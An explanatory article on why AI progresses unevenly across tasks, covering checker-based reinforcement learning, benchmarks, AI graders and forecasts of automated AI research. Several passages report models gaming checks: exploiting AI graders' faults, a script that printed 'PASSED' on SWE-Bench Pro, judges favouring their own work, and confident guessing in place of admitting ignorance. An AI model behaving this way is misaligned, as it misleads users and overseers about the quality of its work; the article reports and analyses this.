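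The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that wants one AI system to check another's work. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem with its over-generous judge. The Center's critic agent did improve the freelance projects, so AI checking has some value, but a model that prefers its own report to a better one can't be trusted to decide when the report is finished.

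GPT-6.2 Astra's users have noticed a similar weakness. The model leads on GDPx and does very well on hard problems with a clear goal, but thezvi argues in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it struggles to work out what the user wanted. At the media company Every, nobody in a 30-person team who tried the model for real work switched to it. These are opinions rather than measurements, and some mathematicians and researchers like the model a lot, but the complaints are consistent with the 17-point gap.

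Opinions of Fable 5.2 are higher. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who ran the consultant experiment, tried it before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. When Mollick asked it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick didn't give a person the same request, so the example shows how much the model can do from one instruction, but not whether it does better than people.

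### Guessing

Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses no longer have much to do with simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts). That may be right for the tasks Mollick tried, but many leading models still often guess when they don't know something.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark consists of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't lower the score but a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the penalty because most tests treat a wrong answer and no answer alike, which rewards guessing. In November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than correct ones. By September 2026, the top score was 44, from GPT-6 Astra.

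The firm also reports how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The table gives these rates for autumn 2026. The last column applies each rate to a model that failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20 |
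| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A model with high accuracy can also guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, 67%, but a score of only 43, so it must have answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly, or nearly three-quarters of those it didn't get right.

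The questions test what a model remembers, but an agent writing a report can look things up, so it would probably make fewer mistakes than these rates suggest if, and only if, it recognised that it needed to check. A professional who isn't sure of a figure can leave a note saying so. If an agent fills the gap with a plausible guess, the reviewer has to check every figure. For the company with 100 reports and 30 rewrites, AI stops saving time once a review takes 98 minutes, even if the reviewers catch every mistake.

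## Why some tasks are reached before others

The main explanation for AI's uneven record is that models improve fastest on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result quickly and objectively. If an agent writes faulty code, for example, a good set of tests fails within seconds. Models improve more slowly on judgement-heavy tasks, where only experts or the passage of time can show whether the work was good. A reviewer has to check every figure in an AI-written report, for instance, because no program can do it.

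### How a checker trains a model

AI companies first train a model on huge amounts of text, which teaches it to predict what comes next. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and its scores change how it behaves later:

1. The model gets a task, such as a bug to fix, and makes several attempts. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt. For a bug, the checker is a set of tests, and the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
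3. The training software compares each score with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In the simplest version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log p

Here r is the attempt's score, b is the average score, and p is the probability the model gave to that attempt. The term ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, b is 0.25, so the weight r − b is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A checker is therefore useful only on tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

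The method needs a lot of scores. If a company trains a model on 10,000 programming tasks with eight attempts at each, it needs 80,000 scores. At 30 seconds per test run, these take about 670 hours of computing, which 700 machines can do in an hour. If the tasks were business strategies and an expert needed two hours to assess each attempt, the scores would take 160,000 hours, or a year's work for 80 people, and the experts would often disagree. Waiting for the real outcome is no better, because a company can follow only one strategy at a time and a good plan can fail when a competitor cuts its prices.

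The timing of recent progress fits this account. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computing. Without buying more chips, a company that uses 1% of its computing for this training can increase the amount tenfold, but one that already uses half can at most double it.

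A checker also helps after training, because an agent can run the tests, see a failure and try again. Marcus thinks much of the recent advance comes from tools such as code interpreters and verification software, not from bigger models. His explanation leads to nearly the same list of tasks as one based on training, since both depend on having something to check against. Epoch AI's data don't show which explanation is right. Progress has not sped up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up, but Marcus could equally point to the missing tools. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so it might miss a real speed-up.

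### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have an almost perfect way to check their work. Studios sell a game as machine code and keep the source code, so the hobbyists reconstruct it one function at a time. They write code that should do the same thing, translate it with the compiler the studio used, and compare the result with the original byte by byte. A match shows that the new function does the same thing as the original, and a near match shows which instructions differ.

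This work used to take volunteer teams years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it far faster, and that the hobbyist site decomp.dev had announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) also attributes the agents' success to the automatic comparison with the original.

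The check covers only what the code does. Compilers normally discard variable names and comments, so a function can match perfectly and still be very hard to read. An agent that works only towards a match doesn't need to make the code readable.

The approach also works on other software. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The agents completed some tasks that METR describes as weeks long, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase.

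### Other explanations

Programming has several other advantages. The internet is full of code, the work takes place entirely in text, customers pay well for it, and AI companies need programmers themselves. Mistakes are also usually cheap, because a programmer can undo a bad change. Each of these could explain why AI got good at programming early, but they make different predictions about other work:

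| Explanation | AI should be strong at | AI should be weak at |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | Mathematics, contests, rebuilding games | Strategy, choosing research topics, good prose |
| Amount of written training data | Popular programming languages, ordinary prose | Rare languages, private code |
| Work done entirely in text | Emails, memos, code | 3D models, video, floor plans |
| Commercial demand, including AI companies' own | Office work, AI research | Pure mathematics |
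| Cost of errors | Work that is easy to undo | Medicine, live computer systems |

Progress in pure mathematics is evidence against commercial demand as the main reason AI reaches some tasks first. Number theory has few paying customers, although a famous proof is good publicity for an AI company, and AI systems have proved results there that no mathematician had. This progress is also hard to explain by the amount of training data, because people have written far less Lean than Python, yet models now produce millions of lines of Lean proofs.

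Prose, by contrast, has more training text than anything else but no automatic check. In *AI #196*, thezvi writes that AI systems "remain remarkably bad at it". The same post quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has tried to get models to write detective fiction. They did better when Piper asked them to predict the next scene of an obscure novel than when asked to write one. That suggests training on text taught them to write decently, and that something in their later training makes them worse at it. Judgments of prose are matters of taste, though, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing.

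Everyday office work is a problem for both the text and the demand explanations. ShellBench, a benchmark based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, tests personal tasks that involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three of its runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. Nearly all of this work is text, and companies would like to sell an agent that could do it. The results are less informative about the checking explanation, because ShellBench scores the tasks and developers could train on similar ones.

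Whether a task can be done in text still matters a good deal. This best explains the results of the Remote Labor Index, where agents wrote reports well enough but produced misshapen 3D models.

The harm an error could do is a better guide to where people will let AI act than to how capable the AI is. Models did very well on written medical cases, but clinicians made every decision in the Nairobi clinics. A company may keep an agent off its live servers for the same reason, however well the agent does in tests.

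### When a check isn't enough

A task can have an objective score and still be hard for AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

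METR uses these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper than the person below that budget and more expensive above it. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain, though it considers this figure very uncertain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

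The speedrun is harder than fixing bugs partly because each check takes a whole training run on expensive hardware, and a 1% gain is easy to mistake for chance. Most ideas also fail, even those of the record holders. An objective score therefore helps much less when it is noisy and expensive to obtain. Newer models may have done better.

OpenAI's internal records also fit this explanation only partly. The company's agents had their lowest published success rate on code that runs finished models, even though that code can be tested and the company badly needs it. The results for diagnosing outages, which is hard to check, fit the explanation better.

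Some of the apparent pattern may come from what researchers choose to measure. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tasks with clear-cut answers because a program has to grade them. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about, partly because employers struggle to judge even human workers on open-ended tasks.

### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of this work directly by including tasks that need judgement and matter for automating AI research.

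In one task, models designed new evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. A good evaluation measures something worth knowing and isn't easy to cheat on. METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

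The models are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would call useful, since no design met that standard. Still, this is decent progress for one year, and it makes a permanent limit look unlikely.

METR still sees exponential growth on verifiable tasks but has no growth rate for judgement. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

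This evidence covers only two kinds of task, and one organisation's staff judged the evaluation designs, so it is weak support for a claim about judgement in general. Other evidence also supports the claim. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Epoch AI has built a test called InnovationEval to find out whether AI can automate AI research, and the early answer in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is "No".

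### Hard-to-check work that AI does well

Checking is only part of the explanation, because AI also does well at some tasks that have no automatic checker. Persuasion is one possible example, since AI out-argued champion debaters and no program can mark an argument. The memos and spreadsheets in GDPval are a better example. Only another expert can judge them, yet GPT-5.4 did as well as or better than professionals in 83.0% of comparisons.

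The two findings make sense together if training on text and training with a checker do different things. A model trained on text learns to imitate the people who wrote it, which can make it as good as competent professionals at work they have often written down. To go far beyond them, it needs feedback that doesn't come from human examples, which a checker provides. The persuasion results fit this fairly well, since once the researchers slowed AI to human pace, it only matched the best debaters.

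GDPval can't confirm this conjecture because a win-or-tie rate doesn't show how much better the winning memo was. It would be wrong if AI systems not trained on scores for strategies or research plans began to produce ones that experts found far better than any colleague's.

### Turning judgement into a score

AI companies can try to make judgement-heavy work checkable by using a scoring guide, or rubric, in which an expert breaks good work down into criteria that a grader can check one by one. A rubric for a legal memo, for example, might give three points for citing the right statute, two for noticing that a deadline has passed and one for a clear recommendation. An AI model can then use the rubric to mark thousands of memos overnight.

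The scoring guide covers only what the expert thought of in advance. Noticing that the client asked the wrong question is often the part of the job that needs the most judgement, but training won't encourage a model to do it if the guide gives no points for it.

Another way is to collect experts' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement about AI safety research this way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, commented on them and said how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements marked as strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals in which one was judged better. They estimate that human researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

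Claude Fable 5 agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), compared with 46 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the model was clearly behind people and barely distinguishable from chance. The test probably also overstates human agreement, because it leaves out the comparisons that the experts found hardest. The 92 pairs are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one, which takes tens of thousands of scores.

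An AI grader could supply those scores, but models tend to learn to exploit the grader's mistakes during training. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good reports and 10% of bad ones. A model that writes a good report one time in five gets a pass 27% of the time (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10). If the model then writes a bad report full of confident, invented figures, and the grader passes that style 60% of the time, training will strengthen the style because it scores more than twice the model's average.

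Something like this may already be happening. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but AI graders do have faults a model could exploit. The Center for AI Safety's judge was too generous, for example, and models prefer their own work. Automatic checks can be exploited too, as the script that printed "PASSED" on SWE-Bench Pro showed, but an engineer can fix a faulty test permanently, whereas it is not obvious what to fix in a grader's taste.

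Colgate uses AI models to simulate customers in its market research and claims 90% accuracy. thezvi expects this to work well for any single question but warns against optimising too hard against the simulated customers. A company that tested 20 slogans this way would probably learn something useful, but if it tested a million and kept the winner, it might well get one that scores highly in the simulation and puzzles real customers.

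Human experts can limit the damage by re-marking a random sample of the work, especially the highest-scoring attempts. This gets harder as models improve. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview published by thetranscriptdesk, METR's David Rein points out that people need another way to trust a result when the work would take them a very long time or needs expertise they don't have. In mathematics, Lean's kernel already provides one, and it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person fully understood. Nobody has built an equivalent for a research plan or a business strategy.

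## How fast coverage is growing, and the forecasts

Coverage is the share of tasks on which AI meets a human standard. To measure its growth, someone would have to test people once on a fixed list of tasks, then test the best AI system on the same list every few months. Nobody has done this for long across many professions. GDPval comes closest, but it is little more than a year old. Researchers instead track a general index of ability, time horizons in different fields, and the job tasks people use AI for.

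### A single scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into a single score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, then gives each model the score that best fits its results. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that plots the index. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can change older scores by a few points.

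Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

| Record holder | Released | ECI |
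|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Successive records can be too close to tell apart. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and the 90% interval for each is about six points wide. Fable 5.2's jump to 174 is much larger. A line that starts at o1-mini's score and rises 14 points a year reaches about 167 in November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly half a year ahead of the trend. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 169. It will take a few more releases to tell whether the trend has changed.

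Naam's rule is that each five-point gain goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon therefore doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, compared with every ten months at the older rate of 6 points a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, found that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.

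Neither rule converts the index into a share of tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same index score but scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

### Time horizons outside software

METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons already differed more than a hundredfold between benchmarks. The best models managed coding and reasoning tasks that take people an hour or more, but their horizon for operating ordinary computer programs through the screen was about two minutes. METR used existing benchmarks and mostly estimated the human times, so these figures are rougher than its software ones.

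If horizons are growing at similar rates in different fields, the gap between two fields can be expressed as a delay. Coding's one-hour horizon is 30 times computer use's two minutes, a gap of 4.9 doublings. Computer use would therefore reach any given horizon about 18 months after coding if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 34 months after it if they double every seven. A thousandfold gap would mean a delay of about three years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

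Coverage growth is probably best thought of as AI reaching different fields at different times, so a field that looks hopeless today may be only a few years behind programming. The weak point is the assumption that AI improves equally fast in every field. METR has no growth rate for tasks that need judgement, and AI's progress on those could fall further and further behind.

### Counting the tasks in a job

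Anthropic's Economic Index sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the O\*NET job task they most resemble, then counts how many of each occupation's tasks appear. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters of the tasks in about 4%.

These figures are nearly two years old, and they measure use, not ability. Drafting contracts counts even if people throw away Claude's drafts, while a task Claude could do well doesn't count if nobody thinks to ask. The figures also don't account for how long each task takes. If an accountant's job has 20 listed tasks and people use Claude for five of them, the figure is 25%, even if those five take only two hours a week.

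Adoption of AI has grown much more slowly than its abilities. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it every day.

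By then, models had matched or beaten experienced professionals on most GDPval tasks for at least half a year. Yet roughly five in six employees did not use AI daily, including many who write the kinds of documents that GDPval tests. Some have good reasons, such as confidential data or the effort of checking the results. AI's abilities therefore can't be inferred from adoption figures, or adoption from abilities.

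### Extrapolating a time horizon

Most forecasts start from a formula for exponential growth:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon today, d is the doubling time and t is the number of months from now. Solving for the time needed to reach a target horizon H gives:

t = d · log₂(H/h₀)

In a chart reproduced by Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the strongest models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times longer than 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, models would reach a work-year in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, they would take just over 39 months, until early 2030.

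OpenAI's internal records give a much lower start. These are the results for both, with the two October 2026 horizons that those records imply:

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Months at d = 3.6 | Months at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, estimated from benchmarks | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 39 |
| 2.2 hours, real work, 50% success | 40 hours | 4.2 | 15 | 29 |
| 16 minutes, real work, 80% success | 40 hours | 7.2 | 26 | 51 |

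The bottom row takes longer than the top one to reach a target that is 50 times shorter. Still, because growth is exponential, even a large error in the starting point moves the date by only a few doublings. A tenfold error in h₀ is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. Naam similarly notes that a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

The doubling time matters more, but it is poorly known for real work. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates, the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a doubling time of about 23 months. At that rate it would reach a 40-hour week in 14 years. The 50% horizon from the same records doubled about every five months and would reach 40 hours in only 21 months. Both estimates cover the same company, agents and seven months, but two noisy points can't establish a rate, so neither date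 deserves much trust.

Very long time horizons may also stop being a useful measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues that long projects are easier to divide up than short ones. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month of work on an online shop into the checkout page, the stock list and so on. If a year-long project is a bundle of two-week tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

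Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams bother with. A METR colleague has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, because the time a team needs and the time one person needs are about to diverge.

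### Why the AI Futures Project expects 2027

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

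The project's favourite simple method for the first milestone extrapolates coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially:

t = d · log₂((u_AC − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. That is log₂(19/1), or 4.2 doublings, and about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well:

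| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on METR's trial | 5 months | 44 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 |
| 4, Anthropic's staff survey | 3.5 months | 9 |

Methods based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took some comfort from this, but the agreement is only slightly reassuring, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods. The project also admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

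Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress from AI alone. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a log scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the researcher:

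| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
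| The project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It matters a lot here because people still supply nearly all the main ideas at the leading companies, and a model that chose as well as they do would remove the main reason for keeping those people.

The dates amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because the staff reports, the automation levels and METR's estimate all rely on information from Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only a factor of 1.3, and AI's 80% share of that would be a factor of about 1.2.

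The last method also relies on a model that may be wrong. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which that speed-up happened and used them to predict what would come next. This makes sense if the model is right and the speed-up was one of its unlikely outcomes, but less sense if the model is wrong, and its low probability for the speed-up is some evidence that it is. They looked for a mistake in the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

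The evidence on research taste is mixed too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. But those tasks were verifiable, and models have done worse on work that only experts can assess, such as the *TASTE* proposals and METR's evaluation designs.

Others put the dates somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning.

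### Faster or slower than the trend

If better AI speeds up the work of making AI better, each doubling should come sooner than the last. If the first takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, ten doublings take 23 months, compared with 36 at a constant pace. An unlimited number would fit into 36 months, though no real process does that. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, ten take 57 months. A small disagreement about acceleration can therefore produce a huge one about dates.

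Exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates in the way just described. METR also rejected the S-shaped logistic curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will level off.

Anthropic's recent speed-up is the main evidence that the feedback has started. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

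The Epoch index doesn't yet show the slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing. Its newest scores are above the trend.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, lists other things that could slow progress. A worldwide shortage of computing around 2028 could have a larger effect than expected, AI may need a kind of lasting memory that notes in a text file can't replace, and improvement may get harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project worries about running short of good training data. His colleague Brendan Halstead suggests that a lack of trust in the agents could limit automated coding. If models' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill, people will have to keep checking the work,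 and uplift will grow more slowly than the surveys suggest.

Companies or governments could also deliberately slow AI development, though modest measures may have little effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly everything. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

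### Researchers, panels and economists

Larger groups have usually given much later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year difference comes largely from the wording of the questions. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before. Both facts suggest that the typical researcher had no firm view.

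The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. In late 2025 the median panellist expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in 2024. This forecast of steady adoption could turn out right even if AI's abilities improve much faster.

Economists who expect AI to have a small effect on productivity often reason from shares of tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI, that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task would cost about 14% less. Multiplying the three gives a predicted productivity gain of roughly 0.65% over the whole decade.

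The structure of that argument still holds, but its numbers are out of date because they rest on studies of AI from before agents. If AI could profitably take over 60% of exposed tasks and halve their cost, the same calculation would give 6%. It also leaves out new products and faster research, which matter most to people who expect an acceleration. However, the company data on programming suggest that large savings on one task can produce only small gains in finished work when people still have to review everything.

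Alexander forecasts ability and adoption separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls the time from that point until AI does half of such jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 50% chance that it is under ten years and a 25% chance that it is under three. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable in them, and AI has so far spread faster. Adding the two medians puts AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs in the 2040s, even though his forecast for the ability itself is fairly early. An economist and an AI researcher can therefore disagree widely about how much work AI will be doing in 2030 while agreeing about what the models can do.

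### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of benchmark results since 2025 have mostly been too slow, while forecasts of AI's effects on real work have often been too fast.

METR's 2025 extrapolation was too slow. Its seven-month doubling time implied that AI would complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) with 50% success by about 2030. 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency that Megan Kinniment of METR had not expected the trend to be exponential at all. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there would reach 12 hours in March 2027, but METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Even the low end of that model's wide interval, about five hours, was about four months ahead of the extrapolation.

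Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading of the data then, but the trend sped up almost immediately. The post also argued that the chart shows little about replacing most workers, and that point has held up better.

Cotra's forecast went out of date faster than anyone else's. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 led with a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the leading horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 18 hours after thirteen months, and she added a bit in case the faster recent trend was real. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, it would reach 41 hours, just above her 80th percentile.

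Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 was released with an estimate of 12 hours. Cotra didn't trust the exact figure, but she noted that the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She withdrew her forecast and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours at the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within the year, which some other forecasters had thought too high.

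The correction may have gone too far, since Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, if it refers to 50% success, is inside her original range and well below 100 hours. METR's November update found continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, but nobody has estimated the newest models' horizons precisely enough to tell whether the correction was too large. Full automation of AI research had not happened by early December.

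Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a bolder prediction about a narrower kind of work. It forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Claude's 180 million lines of proofs, written in a few weeks, make the long 50% horizon plausible, though there is no human completion time to compare them with. The much shorter 90% horizon fits the failure rates OpenAI and Google have reported for agents on short tasks.

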